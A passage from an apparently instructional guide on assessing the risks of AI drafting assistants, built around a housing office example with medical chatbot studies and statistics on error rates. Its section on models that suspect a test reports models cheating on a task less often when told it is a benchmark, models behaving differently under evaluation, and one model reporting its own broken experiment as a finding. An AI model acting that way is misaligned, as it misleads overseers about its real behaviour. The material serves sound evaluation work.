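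OpenAI has responded by making much of this use an intended one. The feature it launched in July lets US users connect their medical records. The company also trained its models to recognise when somebody may need urgent care, and had physicians test the feature before release. It still warns that ChatGPT can make mistakes and doesn't replace professional care. Adopting a foreseen use is a legitimate response to misuse, provided the maker then tests that use as thoroughly as any other.

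### How to find foreseeable uses

Early logs show what people ask the system for. If the housing office runs a trial with a few caseworkers, the reviewers can check whether any decision letter was written before the decision was recorded. That order is a sign that the caseworker relied on the draft to make the decision. The office should repeat the check after approval, because uses change. Rijo (2026), in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, reports that practical advice is now the most common use, at 28.1 per cent of requests. A 2024 review that treated ChatGPT mainly as a writing tool would now fit about a fifth of its use.

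Logs can also show that people work outside the part of a system designed for their task. When OpenAI gave a limited group of users a separate space for health questions, more than 70 per cent of their health conversations took place outside it. Similarly, a housing office caseworker won't see a warning on the decision-letter screen if they ask for a "general reply" and the reply contains a decision.

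**Incentives** help reviewers predict misuse before any logs exist. If managers at the housing office count the cases each caseworker closes, she can close more by letting the draft decide, which saves her the slowest part of the work. Similarly, ECRI expects higher costs and clinic closures to push more patients towards chatbots. OpenAI offers limited evidence of this. It reports that seven in ten US health conversations happen outside 8am to 5pm, but an even spread around the clock would already put 62.5 per cent there, since those times cover 15 of every 24 hours.

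**Analogous products** can provide examples of misuse. The housing office can learn from the medical chatbots that people who get fluent answers from a tool soon ask it for judgements too. It can also ask other councils how their staff use letter templates and older decision software.

**Interviews** can uncover uses that the logs don't record. Few caseworkers will admit to breaking a rule, so it is better to ask what colleagues do when the queue is long, and to promise that nobody will get into trouble for answering. The adviser from the tenants' charity can explain how tenants use the letters, such as showing them to a bank as proof of income.

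### Deliberate misuse

Reviewers need to estimate how much the system adds to a malicious user's ability to cause harm, which is often called **uplift**. They start by describing the harm and the kind of person likely to attempt it, then find out how far that person could get with search engines, books and other tools. To measure the difference, they can give two similar groups of volunteers a harmless task that needs the same skills. Only one group gets the system, and the people marking the results don't know which group had it.

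A rough formula for the added harm is

(N₁ × p₁ − N₀ × p₀) × H

Here *N* is the number of people who try, *p* is their chance of success and *H* is the harm from each success. The subscript 0 means without the system and 1 means with it. In an invented fraud case, 1,000 people try each year without the system and 2 per cent succeed, which makes 20 frauds. With the system, 1,200 people try and 3 per cent succeed, which makes 36. Of the 16 extra frauds, six come from the 200 additional people, and a trial with a fixed number of volunteers would miss those six.

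Such estimates are uncertain because volunteers may be less skilled or less determined than real offenders, and a harmless task may leave out the hardest part of the real one. Even if nobody succeeds in a small trial, someone still might later.

Reviewers should compare what someone could do with the system against what they could do with rival systems and with no AI at all. If the comparison covers only rival systems, every maker can conclude that its own adds almost nothing because the others give the same help, even if together they add a great deal.

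They can consider four controls:

- **Access limits** restrict who can use the system or which data it can reach. They work best when the people with a legitimate need are easy to identify.
- **Filters** block harmful requests or outputs. They also block some innocent ones, so reviewers need to count both kinds of mistake.
- **Monitoring** looks for suspicious patterns of use. It often works only after an attempt, intrudes on users' privacy, and needs somebody with the time and authority to act.
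- **Withholding a feature** stops anyone misusing it through the system, but honest users lose it as well. A developer can also delay a whole release until its filters improve.

Under OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), the company monitors use, can withdraw access, and grants some partners exceptions after looking at who they are, what they propose and what safeguards they have.

At the housing office, the most worrying misuse might be a caseworker using the assistant to find a former partner's new address. The assistant helps her little if she can already open any file in the case system, but a great deal if it is the only tool that can search them all. Writing letters doesn't require searching every tenant's file, so the office can leave out that feature, limit the assistant to each caseworker's own cases and log the files it opens.

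### How far a maker's responsibility goes

AI makers object that they can't be responsible for everything people do with a general-purpose tool. In Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice*, the lawyer Brenda Leong argues that people bear some responsibility for understanding that a chatbot is not their lawyer or doctor. She has a point, since we don't expect manufacturers to prevent every misuse of their products.

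But responsibility for some uses doesn't imply responsibility for all of them. How much a maker should do depends on how foreseeable the use is, how many people it could affect and how cheaply the maker could prevent the harm. Teichmann, in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, likewise treats the duty to anticipate misuse as a matter of proportionality as well as precaution. Applied to the housing office, these considerations separate three uses that the statement doesn't cover:

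| Use | Foreseeable? | Scale | Cheap prevention | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers let drafts decide claims | Yes, if targets reward speed | Could affect many of the 10,000 letters a month | The software drafts no decision letter until somebody records a decision | Prevent it |
| Tenants show letters to a bank as proof of income | Yes, the charity's adviser mentions it | Probably a small share of tenants | A line explaining what the letter doesn't prove | Add the line |
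| A landlord collects letters to guess how much rent tenants can bear | Barely | A few tenants | None that leaves the letter useful | Record it and watch for complaints |

A ban in the terms of use is the easiest measure to adopt, but it may change very little. In October 2025 OpenAI prohibited tailored medical or legal advice without a licensed professional's involvement. The law firm Baker Donelson's alert *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies* pointed out that the tools would keep answering such questions as before. The current policy is narrower and forbids building or offering tools that give other people such advice.

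Blocking a use can also do harm. OpenAI describes a woman whose mother suddenly lost vision. The woman entered the symptoms into ChatGPT, which warned of a possible stroke, and her mother went to hospital. A chatbot that refused every health question would have given no warning.

By contrast, SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI launches Health in ChatGPT a day after lawsuit seeks to block* (2026) reports a lawsuit by Scott Winters, a former pastor. He alleges that GPT-4o dismissed his dizziness as minor, and that he delayed treatment for about six weeks before a blood clot in his lungs nearly killed him. OpenAI selected the first story to promote its product, and no court has yet tested the second, so neither shows how often chatbots help or harm. Together they are a good reason to improve how a chatbot handles urgent symptoms before considering a ban on medical questions.

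### When drafts become decisions

If the housing office lets drafts decide claims, it could also take on the legal duties of the system's maker. *Article 25* of the EU's AI Act gives these duties to an organisation that changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk. CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's Intended Purpose Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden* gives the example of a company whose staff screen job applications with Microsoft's Copilot even though Copilot's terms forbid it. The company might become responsible for a high-risk system without realising it.

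If the housing office is in the EU and deciding claims counts as a high-risk use, its caseworkers' habits might have the same result. The office should ask a lawyer about this and which duties already apply, since the EU amended the AI Act in 2026.

The supplier's terms may also matter. OpenAI's policies forbid automating high-stakes actions in housing and essential government services without human review. A caseworker who presses "send" without considering the claim has reviewed only the wording.

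The lock in the table should come first, because it changes the design and doesn't rely on anyone's memory. A caseworker in a hurry can still enter "refused" just to unlock the draft, so a supervisor should also take a sample of files each month and decide the claims again without seeing the letters. Training can then cover why the rule exists, using a real case in which a draft got a claim wrong.

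If the office instead concludes that its staff want help with decisions and that the assistant could give it, the office needs to write a new statement of intended use and run a separate test on past claims whose correct outcomes it knows. Caseworkers should keep deciding claims themselves until the assistant has passed that test.

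## Rating the consequences

In the housing office's test, 28 of 600 drafts were wrong, but the effect of a wrong draft could range from irritating a tenant to making her lose her home. To rate an error's severity, the reviewer has to work out what it would lead the letter's reader to do.

### From a wrong sentence to a harm

Suppose a tenant gets a small pay rise and asks whether she still qualifies for rent support. The office raised the income limit this quarter, but the draft uses the old one. The reviewer can write out the effect as a chain:

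1. The letter wrongly puts the tenant's income over the limit.
2. She believes it and doesn't renew her claim.
3. Her support stops and she falls behind with the rent.
4. Her landlord evicts her.

The harm depends on the second step. If the tenant were about to leave the city anyway, the same wrong sentence would not harm her.

The Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman's *Guidance on remedies*, written for staff who investigate complaints about English councils, describes several chains like this. When a council fails to pay money it owes, some people fall behind on rent, some borrow, and others cut other spending. Investigators ask what would probably have happened without the council's fault, and reviewers can ask the same about each step.

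An error may not have caused the harm that followed it. The Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman's *New benefits and taxation decisions* summarises a case in which a council took from October 2016 to March 2020 to assess a housing benefit claim correctly. The claimant said the delay had led to her eviction in 2017. The ombudsman found the council at fault but did not blame it for the eviction, because the missing benefit would not have cleared her arrears.

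A reviewer has to predict harm before it happens, without knowing which tenants have other debts. It is better to split the failure into two rows, such as "loses a month's support" and "loses her support and then her home", and estimate separately how often each happens. If she rated every failure by the worst outcome she could imagine, every row would get the top rating, and using only the most likely outcome would leave out eviction.

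### Leaving out the controls

Reviewers should rate severity as if nobody catches the failure. A caseworker would probably spot the old limit, which makes an eviction less likely but no less serious. The detection rating already accounts for her check, so lowering the severity rating as well would count it twice.

In practice, people often mix the two. Under the NHS's safety standards for health software, a project's "initial" risk already takes some existing controls into account, but the standards don't make clear which ones. Safehand, which trains people to use the standards, finds in its *Review of the DCB 0129 0160 standards part 6* (2025) that organisations fill in the risk columns very differently. Safehand counts only what is already part of the setting, such as professional training and common practice, and treats everything else as an additional control.

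That rule is sensible for the overall risk, but severity is simpler to rate because no control should lower it. eHealth Ireland's *Digital clinical safety hazard assessment guide* also has teams record an initial rating, the actions they took and a revised rating. An approver can then see how much of the improvement depends on the controls.

### A five-level clinical scale

*A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) uses the scale below to grade errors in machine-written medical notes. The NHS publishes the same scale, and eHealth Ireland uses a very similar one with "extreme" as the top level.

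| Level | Harm to one patient | Harm to several patients |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | None | Death, permanent life-changing incapacity, or severe injury without early recovery |
| Major | Death, permanent life-changing incapacity, or severe injury without early recovery | Severe injury with early recovery, or severe psychological trauma |
| Considerable | Severe injury with early recovery, or severe psychological trauma | Minor injury without early recovery, or significant psychological trauma |
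| Significant | Minor injury without early recovery, or significant psychological trauma | Minor injury with early recovery, minor upset or inconvenience |
| Minor | Minor injury with early recovery, minor upset, inconvenience or anything negligible | None |

The table combines four grades of harm with a simple count of people. If *g* is the grade, from 1 to 4, and *m* is 0 for one patient and 1 for several, then

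level = g + m

This scale is easy to use but crude. Two deaths and 200 deaths both count as catastrophic, while one death counts only as major. A minor inconvenience to a thousand people gets the same level as a minor but slow-healing injury to one person. An organisation that finds these ratings unacceptable should change the scale before it rates anything.

Some scales leave out numbers. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), clinicians rated wrong medical advice on a World Health Organization scale that runs from no harm through mild, moderate and severe harm to death. The scale grades the harm to each patient, so a single death gets the top rating.

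Wu and colleagues put omissions and wrong actions on a single scale. Physicians rated an action 9 if leaving it out could cause severe harm, and 1 if carrying it out could. The housing office should do the same, because leaving out an appeal deadline can be as damaging as giving the wrong one.

### Numbers, time and unequal harm

Twelve out-of-date drafts in 600 would mean about 200 wrong letters in a month of 10,000 if nobody corrected any. The office can treat this as one kind of wrong letter that occurs 200 times, or as one old document that affects 200 tenants. If it does both in the same row, it will count the tenants twice, in the severity and occurrence ratings. Rating single letters is simpler, but the old document also needs its own row because it could harm more people at once than the staff could help.

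**Reversibility.** The reviewers should ask what harm would remain after the office had done all it could to put things right. According to the Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman, a backdated payment will normally clear a tenant's debt or bring it below the level at which she would face eviction. But the payment alone doesn't cover the cost of a loan she took out in the meantime, and it can't undo an eviction that has already happened.

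**Delay before discovery.** The longer an error goes unnoticed, the harder it is to reverse. An outdated document, for example, keeps producing wrong letters until someone notices. Reviewers should estimate the delay from past cases, since official deadlines may be far too optimistic. Local Government Lawyer's *Ombudsman calls on council to tackle backlog of benefits cases* reports that Luton Borough Council cancelled a woman's housing benefit in 2017 but didn't refer her appeal to the tribunal until 2023. The ombudsman said the referral should have taken no more than four weeks. Another 68 appeals were waiting.

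**Harm can be concentrated on one group.** The office's assistant got 3 per cent of drafts wrong for enquiries in English and 8 per cent for enquiries in other languages. Tenants who wrote in other languages may also find it harder to check a letter against the published rules, so the same error could last longer and harm them more. The Housing Ombudsman's *Compensation guidance*, which covers complaints about landlords, lists disability, young children and a history of mishandling among the things that can make a failure worse. It also counts feeling treated less fairly than others as a form of distress.

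If a failure would harm one group of tenants more than others, the housing office can give that group its own row and write down why the harm would be greater. Adding a point for every "vulnerable" tenant would be too crude. The Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman looks at each person's circumstances and doesn't assume that illness or a low income always makes an injustice worse.

### Money, rights and dignity

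Clinical scales are of little help in rating debt or lost appeals. Wu and colleagues told their physicians to rate only medical harm and ignore financial harm. The *Appendix 10 Risk Matrix* (2023) from RDaSH, an NHS trust, shows how to widen a scale. Staff choose the kind of consequence from a list, then read along that row to find a level from 1 to 5. A wrong letter can cause several kinds of harm, so the housing office should rate each kind and keep the highest level.

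An invented version for the office might look like this:

| Level for one household | Money and home | Rights | Dignity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, minor | A small cost or short delay | The tenant has to ask for an explanation | A clumsy or cold phrase |
| 2, significant | Arrears that a back payment clears | She misses a chance to give her side, but can ask again | The letter wrongly suggests that she lied |
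| 3, considerable | Debts that remain after a back payment | She loses her only chance to appeal | A neighbour learns private details about her |
| 4, major | She loses her home | She permanently loses support she was entitled to | People who learn private details harass her for months |

If the failure affects several households, the level goes up by one, so several avoidable evictions are rated catastrophic. The office counts a family as one household because otherwise almost every eviction would reach level 5. The office still rates physical harm on the clinical scale. For example, the letter that reveals a tenant's new address to a violent partner could lead to the tenant's death.

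Existing guidance can help to order the consequences within a column. In the benefits chapter of its guidance, the Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman suggests a fairly modest payment for the distress of receiving notice that the landlord is seeking possession, and a significant one for an avoidable eviction. Comparing columns is harder, because nobody can calculate how much debt is as bad as a lost appeal. The tenants and the charity's adviser should help set the levels, and the office should agree on them before it rates its own failures.

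The Housing Ombudsman's descriptions of its five levels of impact are useful to a reviewer, but the compensation attached to them is not a good measure of harm. The levels run from minimal, where the remedy is only an apology, to severe and long-term, where it is £1,000 or more on top of any money the resident lost. Investigators value the consequences of a particular fault, which may be only a small part of what the person suffered. The Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman acknowledges that a repeatedly missed bin collection might lead to a payment, while a case involving a death in care might lead to none if the only fault was in the records and it caused no injustice.

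### Which errors in clinical notes were most serious

Asgari and colleagues ran 18 experiments with 25 consultations each, most of them mock appointments with a family doctor. In most experiments, GPT-4 wrote notes from the transcripts, and the team changed the prompt or workflow each time to reduce errors. The experiments produced 450 notes in total.

Two doctors checked each note. They marked a sentence as a hallucination if the transcript didn't support it, and marked clinically relevant parts of the transcript missing from the note as omissions. A senior clinician settled disagreements. An error was "major" if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected. This rating measures severity before controls, and it depends on what the note's reader would do.

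| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences checked | 12,999 in the notes | 49,590 in the transcripts |
| Errors | 191 (1.47%) | 1,712 (3.45%) |
| Share of errors that were major | 44% | 16.7% |
| Major errors | 84 | 286 |
| Major errors per 100 notes | 19 | 64 |

Asgari and colleagues emphasise that a hallucination is more likely than an omission to cause harm. But omissions were about nine times as common, so they accounted for 286 of the 370 major errors, or 77 per cent. A reviewer who concentrated on hallucinations because each is more dangerous would miss most of the major errors.

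Major omissions outnumbered major hallucinations, but the percentages can suggest the reverse because they have different denominators. Major hallucinations affected 0.65 per cent of note sentences and major omissions affected 0.58 per cent of transcript sentences, but the transcripts had almost four times as many sentences as the notes. Counting major errors per note puts both types on the same basis.

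There are still reasons to emphasize hallucinations. "Major" covers a wide range of harm, so 286 major omissions do not necessarily cause more harm than 84 major hallucinations. Major hallucinations were also most common in the plan, the part of a note that often contains instructions for colleagues or patients. Only 10 per cent of major omissions concerned the plan or the information given to the patient.

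The totals also mix good and bad versions of the system. One experiment, in which the model extracted a list of facts before it wrote the note, produced 25 of the 84 major hallucinations and 47 of the major omissions. Another version produced 61 major omissions. After three rounds of changes to its prompt, the team reported no major omissions and two major hallucinations. But that result came from only 25 notes, so the true rate of major omissions could still be as high as about 11 per cent of notes.

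All the researchers worked for Tortus AI, whose note-writing product supplied the first prompts, so they had an interest in showing that their changes worked. They did publish the results of the versions that failed. GPT-4 is also an old model, but newer ones seem to have a similar weakness. *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation* compared hospital records for patients with acute poisoning and found an average of 1.45 omissions per record for GPT-5.1 and 0.68 for physicians, with no clear difference in invented content. Similarly, in one of Asgari and colleagues' experiments, clinicians' notes left out less than the model's but had slightly more hallucinations.

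### Similar accuracy, different dangers

Two systems with similar average scores can differ in how often they make dangerous mistakes. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Development of a Framework for Evaluating Large Language Model Safety and Reliability*, gave six models 54 difficult emergency cases from a Chinese hospital, three times each. Two emergency physicians scored the diagnosis, next steps and treatment from 1 to 5 without knowing which model had produced them. An answer counted as dangerous if any of these three parts scored 2 or less.

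| Model | Average score out of 15 | Dangerous answers out of 162 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 13.89 | 3 (1.9%) |
| DeepSeek R1 | 13.80 | 2 (1.2%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.12 | 5 (3.1%) |
| GPT-5.1 | 12.90 | 12 (7.4%) |
| Grok 4 | 12.65 | 11 (6.8%) |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 11.53 | 11 (6.8%) |

GPT-5.1 averaged 0.9 points less than DeepSeek R1, and the team considered a gap of less than 1.5 points too small to matter clinically. But GPT-5.1 gave six times as many dangerous answers as DeepSeek R1, and about as many as DeepSeek V3.1, which had a much lower average.

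Average scores were still informative, because the two models with the highest averages also gave the fewest dangerous answers. Liu and colleagues mainly stress that 1.5 per cent of those two models' answers were dangerous, compared with 6 per cent for the other four. They warn against ranking those four against each other, because dangerous answers were rare. They also report that Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek R1 had different weaknesses despite the same overall failure rate, but this finding rests on two answers in each of two categories. All six models date from 2025, and the Chinese prompts may have favoured DeepSeek's.

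Only three of the 34 combinations of model and case that produced a dangerous answer did so in all three attempts. In one case, the patient appeared to have had a stroke but had a tear in his aorta, so drugs that prevent clotting could have killed him. DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 3 Pro each reasoned correctly in two attempts and recommended such drugs in the third. A reviewer should rate the severity of the dangerous answer itself, because averaging it with the two good ones would make it look harmless.

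An answer can also be accurate but unsafe. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* scored accuracy and safety separately on patients' questions about breathing problems. Some answers gave relevant information about the disease but failed because they left out an essential warning sign.

If the housing office compares two assistants, it should count their errors at each severity level. Both might make errors in 28 of 600 drafts, but one's errors could all be clumsy phrasing while the other gives the wrong income limit each time.

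### Rating four letters

The office rates four invented failures on its own scale, one letter at a time and with no credit for the caseworker's check.

| Failure | What the tenant does | Harm if nobody catches it | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The letter contains a clumsy phrase | She reads the sentence twice | Brief annoyance | 1, minor |
| The letter asks for a payslip she has already sent | She sends it again and waits | Her support is late, and she has arrears until it arrives | 2, significant |
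| The letter leaves out the appeal deadline | She appeals too late | She loses her only chance to challenge the decision | 3, considerable |
| The letter uses last quarter's income limit | She doesn't renew her claim | She wrongly loses her rent support and then her home | 4, major |

The third rating doesn't assume that the decision was wrong. If the decision was correct, the tenant has lost her right to appeal but no money. If she would have won her appeal, the omitted deadline could cost her as much as the old income limit, so that outcome needs a separate row at level 4.

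The fourth rating applies if the failure ends in eviction. If a tenant loses a month's support and the office pays it back before she has to borrow, the harm is level 2. The row for the old document itself would be level 5, because the document could cause several households to lose their homes.

The charity's adviser might dispute the first rating. If the phrase is "you may wish to send further evidence", for example, the tenant could misread it and lose her support. Before settling on a 1, the office should show the phrase to a few tenants and ask what they would do next.

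## Estimating how often failures occur and how often they are caught

A tenant could lose her home if a letter uses last quarter's income limit. The number of tenants at risk depends on how often the assistant drafts such a letter and how often a caseworker corrects it before sending. Reviewers using FMEA rate these as occurrence and detection, and each needs its own test. To estimate occurrence, reviewers check drafts for errors before caseworkers edit them. To estimate detection, they give caseworkers drafts with known errors and check whether those errors remain in the final letters.

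### Sampling from real use

The housing office's 600 test drafts can represent its 10,000 monthly letters only if the enquiries behind them are typical. The safest method is to number every enquiry that arrived over a month and have a computer pick 600 at random. People who choose by hand tend to pick clear, complete enquiries and skip those that are hard to read, such as a photo of a stained page.

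*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* describes a pilot in which 31 physicians used an AI tool in their real work. Over two months, they created 7,545 notes with it and rated 356 of them for invented content, omissions, accidental inclusions and bias. If physicians in such a pilot choose which notes to rate, they may skip the busiest days, when errors could be most common. Selecting the notes at random avoids this problem.

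Reviewers sometimes have good reason to sample unevenly, but they then have to correct for it. Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*, had a physician check 100 AI-drafted replies to patients, who found errors in 57. But the team had chosen half of the 100 from messages that an automated checker had flagged. Two versions of the checker flagged only 22 and 20 per cent of the full set of 1,570, so 57 per cent is probably too high an estimate for ordinary drafts.

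The correction is to weight each group by its share of real use. The office found errors in 3 per cent of drafts for enquiries in English and 8 per cent for other languages. Suppose other languages made up only a tenth of its post, and the reviewers had added extra ones to compare the groups. The overall error rate would then be

0.9 × 3% + 0.1 × 8% = 3.5%

and not the 4.7 per cent that comes from dividing 28 by 600. The office drew its 600 at random, so it can use 4.7 per cent as it stands.

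### How far a count can be trusted

The test found 12 out-of-date drafts in 600, or 2 per cent, but another 600 would probably have given a different count. An **exact confidence interval**, also known as a Clopper–Pearson interval, shows how different the true rate could plausibly be. Its upper end is the rate *p* at which a sample of 600 would contain 12 or fewer failures only 2.5 per cent of the time:

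Σ C(600, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)⁶⁰⁰⁻ᵏ = 0.025, summed over k = 0 to 12

The 95 per cent interval runs from about 1.0 to 3.5 per cent, so between 100 and 350 drafts a month could be out of date. Its lower end is the failure rate at which 12 or more failures would turn up only 2.5 per cent of the time. In a spreadsheet, BETA.INV(0.025, 12, 589) gives the lower end and BETA.INV(0.975, 13, 588) gives the upper.

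The common approximation, 2 ± 1.96 × √(2 × 98 / 600), gives an interval of 0.9 to 3.1 per cent. This interval is symmetrical, so its upper end is too low when failures are rare. If the reviewers find no failures, the interval has zero width, as if they had proved that the failure never happens.

Small samples give very wide confidence intervals. In *Quality assessment of large language model–generated prior authorization letters in nephrology*, one of 29 letters drafted by ChatGPT-5 contained a false statement, which was a citation of a trial about a different kind of drug. The published rate is 3.5 per cent, but the exact confidence interval runs from about 0.1 to 18 per cent. For a clinic planning to send a thousand such letters, that range corresponds to between about one and 180 letters with a false statement.

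### When no failures turn up

None of the 600 drafts told a tenant to leave her home. If the true rate of this failure is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent drafts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that would still give a clean result 5 per cent of the time is the solution of

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

which is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the **rule of three**. With no failures in 600 drafts, the 95 per cent upper bound is 3/600, or 0.5 per cent. In a month of 10,000 letters, up to 50 drafts could tell a tenant to leave home.

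The true number may well be zero, but the test can't distinguish zero from 50. To bring the bound down to one draft a month, the office would need to check 30,000 drafts without finding a failure, which is every letter it sends under one quarter's rules. The rules would have changed by the time it had the evidence. If a single failure turned up, the bound would rise from 3/n to about 4.7/n.

### Repeated runs of one question

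Running 60 enquiries ten times each gives an *n* of 600 drafts, but less evidence than running 600 different enquiries once each. If the assistant handles a question about student tenants correctly once, it will probably do so again, and the other nine runs don't test how it handles tenants with lodgers.

A standard formula estimates how many independent cases the drafts are worth:

effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

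Here *m* is the number of runs per enquiry and *ρ* is the correlation between runs of the same enquiry, which is 0 if they fail independently and 1 if they always succeed or fail together. With ten runs each and a correlation of 0.5, the 600 drafts give as much information as about 109 independent ones. If no failures were found, the upper bound would then be roughly 275 bad drafts a month instead of 50.

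Repeats are useful for finding occasional failures on one important case, like those in Liu and colleagues' emergency cases. The office should spend most of its effort on new enquiries and repeat only the few where a mistake would be severe.

Failures on different enquiries can also share a cause. If one old document caused all twelve out-of-date drafts, 2 per cent is still a fair estimate of how often drafts will be out of date while that document is in the folder. It is a poor forecast for next quarter, when the office might leave no old documents in the folder or several of them.

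### Looking for rare failures

Targeted testing concentrates on the cases most likely to go wrong. Suppose one enquiry in 100, or about 100 a month, mentions an eviction notice or a quarrel with a landlord. The reviewers collect 300 of these enquiries from past years, and no draft tells the tenant to leave. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1 per cent for this group, or about one draft a month.

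The other 9,900 letters are still covered only by the ordinary sample, so the bound for the whole office remains around 50. It falls to about one only if the office has a good reason to think the failure can't arise anywhere else, for example because the software blocks any other letter that mentions moving out. If the targeted test finds failures, the reviewers must scale the failure rate by the group's share of the post. Three failures in 300 would be 1 per cent of a group that makes up 1 per cent of the post, which is one draft a month rather than 100.

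Reviewers can extrapolate from their tests to estimate risks they can't observe directly. They might run several hundred enquiries many times each, estimate each enquiry's chance of failure, and plot how the highest chance grows as they add more enquiries. Extending the curve to 10,000 enquiries gives a rough estimate of the highest chance of failure among a month's enquiries. This assumes the pattern continues beyond the data, and one new rule about evictions could break that pattern. Reviewers should therefore write the assumption beside the extrapolated rate on the worksheet, and the rate shouldn't replace the upper bound.

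### What weakens test evidence

An interval allows for luck in the draw, but not for differences between the test and real use.

**Unrepresentative questions** are the most common problem. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) point out in *We tried to automate Epoch* that public benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade. They gave six leading models work that their research group, Epoch AI, does regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the criteria Epoch applies to its employees. Epoch would have rejected or revised all of this work if a person had submitted it.

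A follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), compared two newer models that roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks. Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher on Epoch's own tasks. A buyer who looked only at the index would have thought the choice hardly mattered. Epoch's work differs greatly from a housing office's, so its ranking may not hold there either, but the lesson about testing models on one's own work still applies.

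A test can also differ from real use because of a fault in its set-up. In one of Epoch's tasks, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models and set their output limit so low that 22 per cent of runs returned no answer. It then reported the failures as a key finding about what those models could do. Human reviewers can make the same mistake. If the test software cuts letters off after 300 words and the real system doesn't, reviewers may blame the AI system for leaving out appeal deadlines that the test software removed.

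**Test data seen in training** makes scores too high. Hong and colleagues compare a model trained towards a benchmark to a pupil coached for one exam. Models may also have scored higher on the older cases in Yan and colleagues' medical test because they had already seen them. The housing office's enquiries are private, so the model is less likely to have seen them in training. But the office's contractor can cause a similar problem by adjusting the assistant's instructions until the 600 drafts are correct, so each round of adjustment needs a fresh sample.

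**Automated graders** are cheap enough to mark thousands of drafts, but they can share the faults of the system they mark. In Epoch's November tests, Hong found that models preferred their own output to better human work. This was a bias, though a model that prefers its own answer may be right when that answer is better. A grader built on the assistant's own model might similarly approve a letter that contains an error because the letter is confident and tidy, which also makes the error hard to see.

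A grader can also get the total roughly right and the details wrong. In Chen and colleagues' study, the physician flagged 57 messages and the basic version of the AI checker flagged 43. But the checker found only 30 of the 102 specific errors the physician identified, and another 102 of its labels didn't match the physician's. It flagged communication problems in 37 messages, compared with the physician's 16. One physician is an imperfect standard, but taste alone can't explain a gap this large.

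Reviewers can still use a grader if they measure its mistakes on drafts that people have marked. If it flags a share *s* of the wrong drafts and a share *f* of the right ones, and flags a share *a* of all drafts, the true error rate is about

(a − f) / (s − f)

Suppose a grader flags 6 per cent of all drafts, including 60 per cent of the wrong ones and 3 per cent of the right ones. The estimated error rate is (0.06 − 0.03) / (0.60 − 0.03), or 5.3 per cent. This is close to the 6 per cent flagged, but about half of the flagged drafts are fine and 40 per cent of the wrong ones have no flag.

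### Models that suspect a test

A model that recognises a test may behave differently during it. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, reports that within a few months Chinese models went from almost never recognising tests to nearly matching American models.

In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) informally tested two Claude models on a task that tempted them to cheat. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 per cent of attempts, but in 7 per cent when the prompt began "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour". The older Fable 5.1's rate barely changed, from 57 to 53 per cent. The result comes from one artificial task and a couple of days' work, and peralice calls it very tentative.

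Safety tests can make models look less safe than they are in real use. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) examined how six models working as agents responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles. All six did worse in OpenAI's safety tests than in comparable real use. Stating that the agent was in a test made no significant difference, but naming a purpose for the test did. Naming the wrong purpose shifted the results in the opposite direction from naming the right one.

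The two findings may be compatible, because peralice's sentence also contains a hint about what the benchmark measures. A model's behaviour may depend more on what it thinks the test is about than on whether it suspects a test. A reviewer therefore can't correct for suspicion by assuming that real behaviour is a bit worse than the test result, because it could also be better. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, voiced suspicion of testing more often than other recent Claude models. Anthropic said this makes the model's real-world behaviour harder to predict, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

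These studies concern agents facing temptations or obstacles, so there is less reason to expect the effect in a routine letter about rent. The office can still take easy precautions by using real enquiries with the names changed, leaving out labels such as "test case 14", and sending the enquiries through the live system at ordinary times. After launch, it should mark a fresh random sample of drafts in the same way. If the error rate clearly differs from the one in the test, it should use the later figure.

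### Why people miss errors in drafts

**Automation bias** is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when one has the information to see that it is wrong. It matters because many organisations rely on a person reading the output as their main control.

PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises an experiment by Biro and colleagues on work very like the caseworkers'. Twenty primary care physicians from 13 clinics in the Baltimore and Washington area each answered 18 simulated patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply. Four of the drafts contained errors. The researchers checked whether each physician had edited out the errors before "sending" the replies.

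On average, the physicians missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts. Each one was missed by at least 13 of the 20, and only one physician corrected all four. Yet 90 per cent agreed that the drafts were trustworthy, and 75 per cent that they were safe to use.

No group in the experiment checked drafts by a human colleague containing the same errors, so we can't tell how much of the miss rate comes from trusting a machine. Some errors may be hard to see whoever wrote the draft. This hardly matters for a review, because the faulty letter goes out either way. The miss rate may be different in real work. Doctors might miss fewer errors because they take more care with real patients. But four faulty drafts in 18 is a high proportion, and people who rarely meet an error may stop looking for one and miss more.

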